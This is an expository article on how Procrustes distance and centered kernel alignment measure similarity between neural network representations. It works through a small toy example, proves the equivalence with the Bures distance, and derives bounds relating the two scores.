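# Procrustes distance and CKA: how the two measures are related and why they rank neural representations differently

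## What Procrustes distance and CKA compute

Procrustes distance and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how alike two neural network representations are. A representation is the pattern of a network's internal activity in response to its inputs, usually the outputs of all the neurons in one layer. Researchers compare representations to find out, for example, whether two networks trained from different random weights process images in the same way, or which layer of one network matches which layer of another. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) cites a survey that lists more than thirty such measures. Procrustes distance and CKA are computed from the same quantities and ignore the same differences between networks, yet they can rank the same pairs of layers in different orders.

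### From activations to matrices

Both measures compare how a layer from each of two networks responds to the same M inputs, which can be images, sentences or stretches of speech. A researcher records the responses in two activation matrices, X for the first layer and Y for the second. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per neuron in its layer. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, for example, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) recorded the responses of the language model BERT to sentences from a standard dataset. BERT's base version has 768 neurons in each hidden layer.

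Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, output a grid of positions with several channels at each position, so there is some choice about what a row is. One option is to flatten the grid so that each image fills one long row. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, instead give every position of every image its own row and keep only the channels as columns. They point out that after flattening, a measure that ignores rotations does not distinguish an image with coherent spatial structure from one with its positions shuffled.

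A toy case with four inputs and two neurons per layer is enough to show every quantity that follows.

| Input | X, raw | X, centered | Y, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Centering means subtracting each column's mean, which is 3 for the first neuron of X and 1 for the second. This removes any constant offset in a neuron's output, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. In the raw table, the responses to inputs 1 and 2 have an inner product of 5·1 + 1·1 = 6, so they look similar. After centering, the inner product is −4, because the two inputs move the layer's response in opposite directions from its average. From here on, X and Y mean the centered matrices.

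Each row of X is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so X describes a cloud of M points. The principal components are perpendicular axes through this cloud. The first follows the direction in which the points spread most, and each later one follows the direction of greatest remaining spread. The singular values of X measure the spread along these axes. In the toy case they are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41, and the principal components happen to coincide with the two neuron axes. Squaring a singular value and dividing by M gives the variance along its axis. The spectrum is the list of these variances from largest to smallest, here 2 and 0.5.

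The Frobenius norm, ‖X‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(8 + 2) ≈ 3.16. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X, so computing it doesn't require the singular values. The nuclear norm, ‖X‖_*, is the sum of the singular values, 2.83 + 1.41 ≈ 4.24.

The kernel matrix K_X = XXᵀ is M × M and holds the inner product between the responses to every pair of inputs. For the toy X, its rows are (4, −4, 0, 0), (−4, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). K_X has no entries for individual neurons and records only which inputs the layer responds to similarly and how strongly it responds to each.

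### Which differences should not count

The order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 5 in one network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another. If Y were X with its columns shuffled, the direct distance ‖X − Y‖_F would generally be large, even though only the order of the neurons had changed. A sensible measure should give the same score under any reordering.

Procrustes distance and CKA are unchanged by any rotation or reflection of the activation space, including any reordering of the neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues defend this choice in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Rotations preserve all inner products and distances between inputs. Training on rotated activations also yields the same distribution of training runs if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws. A researcher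 who cares what individual neurons do may find this too permissive, and Williams and colleagues describe a stricter metric that allows only a one-to-one matching of neurons.

A measure could also ignore every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions more than others. The argument for this is that the next layer's weights could undo any such map and leave the network's output unchanged. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, so it cannot distinguish between wide layers. They also argue that the relative size of directions carries information, since training depends on it and networks with different random starts develop similar large principal components.

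In the toy pair, Y is X with the first neuron's output halved and the two neurons swapped. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older technique, is invariant to all invertible linear maps, so it scores the two as identical. Procrustes distance and CKA are invariant to the swap but not to the halving of one neuron's output.

### Linear CKA

CKA compares kernel matrices. It treats K_X and K_Y as two long vectors of M² numbers each and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For the linear version, which uses plain inner products as above, this comes to

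CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F).

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance XᵀY, a matrix with one row per neuron of X and one column per neuron of Y. Multiplying the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding the products gives the same sum, so comparing two networks input by input is equivalent to comparing them neuron by neuron. The numerator also equals the sum of the s_i², where the s_i are the singular values of XᵀY.

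In the toy case, XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (2, 0), with singular values 4 and 2, so the numerator is 16 + 4 = 20. The kernel matrices have Frobenius norms √68 and √8, so CKA = 20/√544 ≈ 0.857. CKA is 1 when the kernel matrices are proportional and 0 when no neuron of X correlates with any neuron of Y.

Kornblith and colleagues took the formula for CKA from work on kernel methods published in 2002 and 2012, and they note that linear CKA equals the RV coefficient of 1976 and Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. They also tried a Gaussian kernel in place of inner products and found similar results in most experiments. CKA became popular because of a matching test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and checked how often a layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time,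 against 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of CCA. On Transformer encoders that advantage disappeared, and most of the measures did well. Neither comparison included Procrustes distance, which the paper derives only in an appendix.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance starts from the direct distance between X and Y and allows one of them to turn first:

P(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖_F.

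An orthogonal matrix Q, one with QᵀQ = I, is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so it aligns representations without changing lengths or angles. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best such alignment. It is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed.

There is no need to search for the best Q. Expanding the square gives

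‖X − YQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. Write the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance as XᵀY = USVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and the s_i on the diagonal of S. The trace then equals Tr(SZ) with Z = VᵀQU, which is the sum of s_i z_ii. Z is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries z_ii can exceed 1. The largest possible value is therefore the plain sum of the s_i, which Q = VUᵀ attains, and

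P(X, Y)² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*.

For the toy pair, the direct distance is √14 ≈ 3.74. The best Q swaps the two neurons of Y, which reduces the distance to √(10 + 4 − 2·6) = √2 ≈ 1.41. The remaining distance comes from the halved neuron.

The minimization requires X and Y to have the same number of columns. When one layer is narrower, Williams and colleagues suggest padding it with columns of zeros or reducing both layers to the same number of principal components. Harvey and colleagues showed that neither step is necessary, because the nuclear-norm formula works for any widths and gives the same answer as zero-padding. CKA also works for any widths, because its kernel matrices are always M by M.

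Procrustes distance came out of psychometrics, where researchers needed to align the results of different factor analyses, and Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966. Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, extended the fitting to many point configurations at once and allowed translation and scaling as well as rotation and reflection. The statistical theory of shape, which David Kendall founded in the 1970s, gave the distance a geometric interpretation. In this theory, a shape is what remains of a set of landmark points after removing position, orientation and size. For networks, the M inputs correspond to the landmarks. Classical shape theory treats mirror images as different shapes, but reordering neurons can require a reflection, so the version for networks allows reflections as well as rotations. Word-embedding researchers were already using Procrustes alignment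 to match vocabularies across languages when Williams and colleagues applied the full framework of shape metrics to network representations in 2021. In the same year, Ding and colleagues called the distance a "classical but often overlooked" measure.

### Scale, and the different forms of each measure

Centering makes both measures invariant to translation, and both are also invariant to rotation and reflection. They can differ in their sensitivity to overall scale. Multiplying all of X by a constant changes P(X, Y) but leaves CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels between CKA's numerator and denominator.

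Procrustes distance depends on the size of a representation and CKA does not, and this alone can change how they rank pairs. For example, 2X is the same representation as X at twice the size. The Procrustes distance between X and 2X is ‖X‖_F ≈ 3.16, more than double the 1.41 between X and Y, so Y is the closer match to X by this measure. CKA ranks the pairs the other way, with a perfect score of 1 for X and 2X and 0.857 for X and Y.

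Dividing each centered matrix by its own Frobenius norm before aligning removes it. Ding and colleagues call this standard practice, and the result is the normalized Procrustes distance, which ignores overall scale just as CKA does. It circulates in several forms, all of them functions of one number,

c = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F),

the Procrustes similarity. Papers that derive it from the Bures distance, a distance between matrices used in quantum information theory, call it normalized Bures similarity (NBS).

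| Form | Formula | Range | X and Y in the toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity | c | 0 to 1 | 0.949 |
| Angle | arccos c | 0° to 90° | 18.4° |
| Normalized distance | √(2 − 2c) | 0 to √2 | 0.320 |
| Squared normalized distance | 2 − 2c | 0 to 2 | 0.103 |

Ding and colleagues use "Procrustes distance" for the squared quantity, as does Pasad (2025) in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, while Harvey and colleagues use it for the unsquared one. The angle and both distances go down whenever c goes up, so all four forms rank any list of pairs in the same order of similarity. CKA, 1 − CKA and the arccosine of CKA (31.0° for the toy pair) also rank pairs in the same order as one another.

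The forms differ in whether they satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two representations never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Some clustering and nearest-neighbor methods rely on this property. The angle and the unsquared distance satisfy it, as does the arccosine of CKA, but 1 − c and 1 − CKA can violate it. Williams and colleagues found that 1 − c did so for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks.

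Switching between forms of a measure, such as similarity and angle, preserves the order of single pairs but can change the order of averages. Suppose one group has two pairs with similarities of 1 and 0.5, and another has two pairs at 0.76 each. The second group is closer by average similarity (0.76 against 0.75), but the first is closer by average angle (30° against 40.5°). A study that averages over random seeds before ranking can therefore get a different order depending on which form it uses.

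For single pairs, though, the choice of form can't explain why Procrustes and CKA rank them differently once both matrices have the same norm. The cause must be the two differences that Williams and colleagues note between the formulas. CKA sums the squared singular values of the cross-covariance, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. CKA also divides by the norms of the kernel matrices, while Procrustes divides by the norms of the activation matrices.

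## Why Procrustes distance equals a distance between kernel matrices

Procrustes distance fits a rotation between two networks' neurons, while CKA compares their kernel matrices directly. Harvey and colleagues divide most existing measures into these two families. They group linear regression and CCA with Procrustes distance, and they group CKA with representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares tables of distances between responses. In their main theorem, they prove that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the kernel matrices K_X and K_Y, so it belongs to both families.

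The squared Bures distance between two kernel matrices is

B(K_X, K_Y)² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y),

where F is the fidelity,

F(K_X, K_Y) = Tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½].

A kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, K_X^½, which has the same eigenvectors as K_X and the square roots of its eigenvalues. Fidelity comes from quantum information theory, where physicists describe a quantum state by a positive semidefinite matrix of trace 1 and use fidelity to measure how hard two states are to tell apart. Some texts define fidelity as the square of this quantity.

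### The proof

As shown earlier, Schönemann's best rotation gives

P(X, Y)² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*.

The first two terms depend only on the kernel matrices. Swapping the two factors of a product leaves its trace unchanged, so ‖X‖_F² = Tr(XᵀX) = Tr(XXᵀ) = Tr K_X, and likewise for Y. We still need to show that the nuclear norm of XᵀY equals the fidelity.

XᵀY has one row and one column per neuron, while the matrices in the fidelity have one row and one column per input. To connect them, the proof twice uses the standard fact that GH and HG have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any matrices G and H that can be multiplied in both orders. If GHv = λv with λ ≠ 0, multiplying both sides by H gives HG(Hv) = λ(Hv), so Hv is an eigenvector of HG with the same eigenvalue.

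1. The singular values s_i of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of (XᵀY)(XᵀY)ᵀ = XᵀK_Y X.
2. Moving Xᵀ from the front of this product to the back gives K_Y XXᵀ = K_Y K_X. This matrix is M × M, and its nonzero eigenvalues are still the s_i².
3. Writing K_X as K_X^½ K_X^½ and moving one of the factors to the front gives K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½, again with nonzero eigenvalues s_i².
4. The square root of this last matrix has nonzero eigenvalues s_i. Its trace is their sum, which is the nuclear norm of XᵀY.

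Step 3 is there because K_Y K_X is usually not symmetric, whereas K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½ is positive semidefinite and has a well-defined square root. Since the nuclear norm equals the fidelity, the formulas for P² and B² agree term by term, so P(X, Y) = B(K_X, K_Y).

In the toy case, both kernel matrices have the eigenvectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which contrast input 1 with input 2 and input 3 with input 4. The eigenvalues are 8 and 2 for K_X and 2 and 2 for K_Y. The matrix in step 3 therefore has eigenvalues 8·2 = 16 and 2·2 = 4, and the fidelity is 4 + 2 = 6. The squared Bures distance is 10 + 4 − 2·6 = 2, which equals the squared Procrustes distance after swapping Y's neurons.

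The normalized measures agree for the same reason. NBS divides the fidelity by √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y), which equals ‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F, the denominator of the Procrustes similarity c. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) took NBS from work on optimal transport and proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*. A year later, Williams and colleagues proposed the angle arccos c, which they took from shape theory. By the theorem, NBS is the cosine of this angle.

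Statisticians already knew a version of this result. They had used Procrustes distance to compare covariance matrices, for instance in a study of how pronunciation varies across Romance languages. Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes*, proved the corresponding result for infinite-dimensional covariances. Harvey and colleagues cite this work and suggest that researchers who compare neural networks had missed it because it appeared in technical papers about other problems.

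### Uhlmann's theorem

Rotating or reflecting the activation matrix X leaves its kernel matrix K_X = XXᵀ unchanged. Conversely, any two activation matrices of the same width with the same kernel matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. K_X therefore determines everything about X except how the activations are oriented relative to the neuron axes.

The overlap of two activation matrices of equal size is the sum of the products of their matching entries, Tr(XᵀY). By Uhlmann's theorem, a result from quantum information theory, the fidelity is the largest overlap between any activation matrix with kernel K_X and any activation matrix with kernel K_Y. In the toy case, X and Y as recorded have an overlap of 0, because neuron 1 of X responds only where neuron 1 of Y is silent. Swapping Y's neurons leaves K_Y unchanged and raises the overlap to 6, which is the fidelity and therefore the largest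 overlap possible with these kernels.

The theorem holds for any common width at least as large as the larger of the two kernels' ranks, so adding neurons beyond that does not raise the maximum. It also explains more directly why the two distances are equal. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017) restated the maximum overlap as a minimum distance in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*. They proved that the Bures distance is the smallest Frobenius distance between any matrix A with AAᵀ = K_X and any matrix B with BBᵀ = K_Y. The activation matrices X and Y are one such pair, and rotating them gives the others, so minimizing over all pairs is the same as finding the best rotation between X and Y.

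### Unequal widths, large samples and optimal transport

Like CKA, the Bures distance compares M × M matrices, so it works for layers of any width. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, as Bhatia and colleagues prove. To apply their argument to networks, we represent three layers by the square roots of their kernel matrices, which all have M columns. We then rotate the first and second so that each aligns as well as possible with the third. By the ordinary triangle inequality, the distance between the rotated first and second is at most the sum of their distances to the third. Aligning these two with each other cannot increase the distance between them, so the bound still holds.

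Procrustes distance is therefore a true metric across layers of different widths. Zero-padding does not change its value, but principal component analysis (PCA) can, because reducing a wide layer to the width of a narrow one discards variance. The general formula can be used in knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, trained students to reduce the Procrustes distance between their own hidden layers and the teacher's wider ones. This method outperformed a CKA-based loss on classification with BERT and on instruction-following with OPT, another family of language models. Its gains reached 2 percentage points.

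The theorem also lets us compute the distance from either the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance or the fidelity between the kernel matrices. For 10,000 images and two layers of 768 neurons, the cross-covariance is 768 × 768, while each kernel matrix is 10,000 × 10,000, so the nuclear norm takes much less computation. The fidelity is the better option when there are few inputs and the layers are very wide.

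Harvey and colleagues use the two forms to work out how the distance behaves as more neurons or inputs are sampled. Neuroscientists often record 100 to 1,000 neurons from a brain region that contains far more, and would like to know whether the distance converges as they add neurons. This is hard to see in the rotation form because every new neuron adds a dimension to the rotation. The kernel matrix, however, stays M × M, and after division by the number of neurons it converges to a fixed matrix by the law of large numbers. The distance, suitably scaled, must therefore converge too. When inputs are added instead, the kernel matrices grow, but the matrix of covariances between neurons stays the same size and converges after division by M. The scaling factors cancel in the Procrustes similarity.

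Harvey and colleagues say that the theorem also extends to nonlinear kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel that some researchers use with CKA. The rotation then takes place in the feature space defined by the kernel instead of the space of neurons.

The Bures distance also has an interpretation in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance between paired points, over all ways of pairing points from one with points from the other. For two Gaussian distributions with mean zero and covariances K_X and K_Y, it equals the squared Bures distance between K_X and K_Y.

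These Gaussians have one dimension per input and describe random readouts of a network. A random readout of the first layer is a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs, with each weight drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Computing this sum for all M inputs gives a vector Xw, where w is the vector of weights. Over random draws of w, Xw follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance XXᵀ = K_X. If the weights w for X are paired with the rotated weights Qw for Y, the average squared distance between the two readouts is exactly ‖X − YQ‖_F². The theorem implies that no other way of pairing the readouts gives a smaller average squared distance than the best rotation does.

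The Gaussians have covariances K_X and K_Y, which distinguishes them from the clouds of activations in neuron space, whose covariances are XᵀX and YᵀY. Shuffling the inputs for one network, say X, changes K_X but not XᵀX, so Procrustes distance depends on which input produced which response.

Researchers can apply existing results on averages to neural representations by interpreting the distance in terms of optimal transport. Bhatia and colleagues describe an iterative method for finding the matrix with the smallest total squared Bures distance to several others. Masarotto and colleagues use transport theory to study when such an average exists and is unique. A researcher with ten trained copies of a network could use the iterative method to compute their average representation.

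### Euclidean and Bures geometry

Now that both measures compare kernel matrices, their difference comes down to how each one scales the kernels and which distance it applies. Harvey and colleagues write both similarities as 1 minus half a squared distance:

CKA = 1 − ½ ‖K_X/‖K_X‖_F − K_Y/‖K_Y‖_F‖_F²

c = 1 − ½ B(K_X/Tr K_X, K_Y/Tr K_Y)².

CKA scales each kernel matrix to Frobenius norm 1 and takes the Euclidean distance between them, treating their entries as coordinates. Procrustes similarity scales each kernel matrix to trace 1, which is equivalent to scaling the activations to Frobenius norm 1, and takes the Bures distance. For the toy pair, the Euclidean distance is 0.534, which corresponds to the CKA score of 0.857, and the Bures distance is 0.320, which corresponds to the Procrustes score of 0.949.

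When two kernel matrices have the same eigenvectors, as in the toy case, the Bures distance is the Euclidean distance between their square roots. Otherwise it also involves a rotation. The Euclidean and Bures geometries also give different paths from one representation to another. A Euclidean path mixes the kernel matrices in changing proportions, while a Bures path aligns the activation matrices, mixes them, and then forms the kernel of the mixture. In the toy case, without any scaling, the second eigenvalue stays at 2 on the way from K_X to K_Y, and the first changes as follows.

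| Position on the path | Euclidean | Bures |
|---|---|---|
| At K_X | 8 | 8 |
| Halfway | 5 | 4.5 |
| At K_Y | 2 | 2 |
| As far again beyond K_Y | −4 | 0 |

The last row illustrates the usual objection to Euclidean geometry. The Euclidean path has reached a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, which cannot be the kernel of any activation matrix. Masarotto and colleagues call such weaknesses unavoidable when statisticians treat covariances as points in an ordinary linear space. According to Harvey and colleagues, this kind of extrapolation occurs when researchers optimize CKA by gradient descent.

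The objection matters little for someone who only wants to compare pairs of recorded networks, because every kernel matrix is valid and nothing needs to be extrapolated. Harvey and colleagues decline to argue that Bures geometry is inherently better. They point out that the same sequences of matrices converge under both distances, and advise deciding case by case whether Euclidean geometry is good enough.

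That agreement is for matrices of a fixed size, and the distances can still differ more and more as the number of dimensions grows. One example, which Masarotto and colleagues use for a related purpose, is a kernel matrix with n eigenvalues of 1/n each. Its total variance and its Bures distance from the zero matrix are both 1 for every n, but its Euclidean distance from the zero matrix is 1/√n, which falls to 0.1 at n = 100.

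### The two formulas in matching form

The trace of a positive semidefinite matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is also its nuclear norm. This makes it possible to write the Procrustes similarity with nuclear norms throughout, next to CKA with Frobenius norms throughout:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F)

c² = ‖XᵀY‖_*² / (‖K_X‖_* ‖K_Y‖_*).

The formula for c is squared here so that the numerators match. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also presents the two measures as versions of one formula with different norms. The change of norm leads to inequalities between the scores and affects how much weight each score gives to directions of large and small variance. Tang and colleagues had already compared the measures in 2020, with Σs_i² as the numerator of CKA and Σs_i as the numerator of c.

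## How tightly each measure constrains the other

CKA and Procrustes similarity both depend on the singular values s_i of the cross-covariance XᵀY, so the value of one limits the possible values of the other. For example, a CKA of 0.9 between two layers restricts their Procrustes similarity c to a certain range. For wide layers, the general limits allow almost any value from 0 to 1. The limits are tighter when scores are very close to 1, or when a few directions carry most of the variance in the representations.

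### Bounds from the rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. For any matrix A,

‖A‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_* ≤ √rank(A) · ‖A‖_F.

The left inequality holds because squaring a sum of positive numbers gives the sum of their squares plus positive cross terms. The right inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that among lists with the same length and the same sum of squares, the list with equal entries has the largest sum.

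Harvey and colleagues apply both sides to the matching formulas for CKA and c². Write r_X and r_Y for the ranks of K_X and K_Y. The rank of XᵀY is at most the smaller of these. To find the largest possible c², replace the nuclear norm in its numerator with the largest value the inequality allows, √min(r_X, r_Y) · ‖XᵀY‖_F, and the nuclear norms in its denominator with the smallest, ‖K_X‖_F and ‖K_Y‖_F. The result is min(r_X, r_Y) times CKA. The opposite replacements give the smallest possible c², so

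CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ c² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA.

If both kernels have rank 1, the two bounds are equal and c² = CKA. The gap between the bounds grows quickly at higher ranks. The table shows the range they allow for c when both kernels have the same rank.

| CKA | Range for c at rank 10 | Range for c at rank 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.036 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 to 1 | 0.027 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 to 0.32 | 0.004 to 1 |

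A BERT layer with 768 neurons can reach a rank of 700 on a thousand sentences. At that rank, the upper bound has no effect unless CKA is below 1/700, and the lower bound excludes only values of c near zero.

The bounds are especially loose when CKA is near 1. If CKA is exactly 1, the kernel matrices are proportional and c is also 1, but the rank bound at rank 10 only guarantees that c is at least 0.32.

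No bound that uses only the ranks can have better constant factors. The lower bound is reached when two representations each spread their variance evenly over r directions and have exactly one of these directions in common. Both scores are then 1/r, so c² = 1/r² equals CKA/√(r_X r_Y). Two rank-2 kernels with the same eigenvectors come close to the upper bound when one has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and the other has eigenvalues 1 and 100. Their CKA is 0.0200 and their c² is 0.0392, so c² is 1.96 times CKA. Making the eigenvalues more unequal brings this ratio as close to 2 as we like. Both examples have low scores, so they don't rule out better bounds for high scores.

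Harvey and colleagues also compared the measures on random 10 × 10 matrices. In one set of pairs, they drew the square roots of the two kernels independently from Wishart distributions, which generate random positive semidefinite matrices of a chosen rank. One kernel had rank 1 and the other rank 5. In another set, they made the kernels more similar by adding a random rank-4 matrix to the first square root to get the second. The scores fell within the region that the rank bounds allow, and no single curve related one score to the other. According to Harvey and colleagues, CKA can differ from c by a factor of two or three. The bounds for these ranks give similar factors, since c must lie between 0.21 and 0.32 when CKA is 0.1.

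They conclude that researchers should not expect the two measures to behave alike in practice. The simulation supports this only in part. It shows that one score does not determine the other, even for very small matrices. But it used random matrices with a rank-1 kernel in every pair, so it can't show how far the scores diverge for trained networks.

### An exact relation through participation ratios

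Rank is a crude count of dimensions because a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest one. The participation ratio,

R(A) = ‖A‖_*² / ‖A‖_F²,

is a smoother count. It equals n for a matrix with n equal singular values and drops towards 1 as one singular value comes to dominate. Four singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 4, while 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.64. By the norm inequality above, R(A) always lies between 1 and the rank of A.

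With this definition, the gap between the two scores has an exact formula. Replace ‖XᵀY‖_*² in the formula for c² with R(XᵀY) · ‖XᵀY‖_F², and replace ‖K_X‖_* with √R(K_X) · ‖K_X‖_F, and likewise for Y. The Frobenius norms combine into CKA, which leaves

c² = CKA · R(XᵀY) / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)).

R(K_X) and R(K_Y) are the effective numbers of dimensions occupied by each network's variance, and the denominator is their geometric mean. R(XᵀY) is the effective number of dimensions occupied by the networks' overlap. The score c² is higher than CKA when the overlap occupies more dimensions than the variance, and lower when it occupies fewer. For two identical representations, both scores are 1, so the ratio should be 1. It is, because XᵀY is then XᵀX, which has the same nonzero singular values as K_X.

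The next table applies the identity to the toy pair and to the two examples that test the rank bounds, the first with r = 10.

| Pair | CKA | R(XᵀY) | √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)) | c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | 0.857 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.900 |
| Ten equal variances each, one direction shared | 0.100 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.010 |
| Eigenvalues 100, 1 and 1, 100 | 0.020 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.039 |

Setting each participation ratio in the identity to its lowest or highest possible value gives the rank bounds. These bounds are loose for real layers because the participation ratio is often far below the rank. A 768-neuron layer with rank 700 might have a participation ratio of 10 if the variances of its principal components fall off steeply.

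The two spectra and CKA do not determine c. The spectra determine R(K_X) and R(K_Y), but R(XᵀY) also depends on which directions of one network correspond to which directions of the other.

R(XᵀY) differs from the effective number of shared dimensions, which Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi proposed in 2024. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows how that measure fits into the same family as CKA. In the notation used here, the effective number of shared dimensions equals CKA · √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)), which is 1.47 for the toy pair. It falls to zero as two representations lose their overlap, whereas R(XᵀY) describes only how evenly the overlap is spread, regardless of the overlap's size, and never drops below 1.

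### Bounds from the difference between kernels

Better bounds for high scores come from the difference K_X − K_Y. For these, scale both kernel matrices to trace 1, and let P be the Procrustes distance between the activation matrices scaled in the same way, so that P² = 2 − 2c. The bounds then come from a single chain of inequalities:

P² ≤ ‖√K_X − √K_Y‖_F² ≤ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_* ≤ 2√(1 − c²).

Here √K_X is the positive semidefinite square root written earlier as K_X^½.

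1. The first inequality follows from Uhlmann's theorem. √K_X and √K_Y are themselves possible activation matrices for these kernels, and P is the smallest distance between any two such matrices. The two sides are equal when the kernels have the same eigenvectors, or equivalently when they commute (K_X K_Y = K_Y K_X).

2. The second is the Powers–Størmer inequality, which two mathematical physicists published in 1970. For single nonnegative numbers a and b, it says that (√a − √b)² ≤ |a − b|. This is easy to check, because |a − b| is |√a − √b| times √a + √b, and the second of these factors is at least as large as the first. Powers and Størmer proved that the same holds for positive semidefinite matrices.

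3. The third is one of the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities from quantum information theory. To prove it, align X and Y as well as possible and write all the entries of each in one long vector, x for X and y for Y. These are unit vectors with inner product c. The matrix xxᵀ − yyᵀ has just two nonzero eigenvalues, √(1 − c²) and −√(1 − c²), so its nuclear norm is 2√(1 − c²). Summing over the neurons, an operation called the partial trace, turns xxᵀ into K_X and yyᵀ into K_Y. The partial trace can't increase the nuclear norm, so ‖K_X − K_Y‖_* is no larger. Equality holds when both kernels have rank 1.

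In the toy case, the four quantities in the chain are 0.103, 0.103, 0.6 and 0.632. The first two are equal because the toy kernels share their eigenvectors.

#### CKA between square-root kernels

Because the kernels have trace 1, the square roots have Frobenius norm 1. Their squared distance is therefore 2 minus twice their CKA. Leaving out the third quantity in the chain and halving the others gives a result that Harvey and colleagues derived in 2023:

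1 − c ≤ 1 − CKA(√K_X, √K_Y) ≤ √(1 − c²).

The inequality does not depend on rank, so it is as tight for 700 dimensions as for 10. If the square-root kernels have a CKA of 0.9, the Procrustes similarity c must be between 0.9 and 0.995. If their CKA is 0.5, c must be between 0.5 and 0.87. When the kernels commute, the left side becomes an equality, so c equals the CKA of the square-root kernels, which is 0.949 in the toy case.

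However, this bound is of limited help to a researcher with an ordinary CKA score. CKA(√K_X, √K_Y) usually differs from CKA(K_X, K_Y), as the toy values of 0.949 and 0.857 illustrate. Taking the square root of a matrix replaces each eigenvalue with its square root, so eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The bound shows that Procrustes similarity is closely related to CKA computed on matrices with much more equal eigenvalues, but it does not limit how much the usual CKA score changes when we take square roots.

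#### The participation ratio of the difference

The Euclidean distance between the kernels enters through the third quantity in the chain. Let R_Δ be the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, so that ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*² = R_Δ · ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F². Squaring the chain and dividing by R_Δ gives

P⁴ / R_Δ ≤ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R_Δ.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams proved these bounds in 2024, along with a more general version for kernels with other traces. In terms of c, the lower bound is 4(1 − c)²/R_Δ and the upper bound is 4(1 − c²)/R_Δ. For the toy pair, where R_Δ is 2, the bounds are 0.005 and 0.2, and the actual squared distance is 0.18.

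R_Δ is at least 2. Both kernels have trace 1, so the eigenvalues of their difference add up to zero, and R_Δ reaches its minimum when only two of them are nonzero, one positive and one negative. R_Δ can be much larger if the kernels differ slightly in many directions, and the same Euclidean distance then corresponds to a much larger Procrustes distance. The table shows this for a Euclidean distance of 0.1.

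| R_Δ | Nuclear norm of K_X − K_Y | Range for c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.93 to 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

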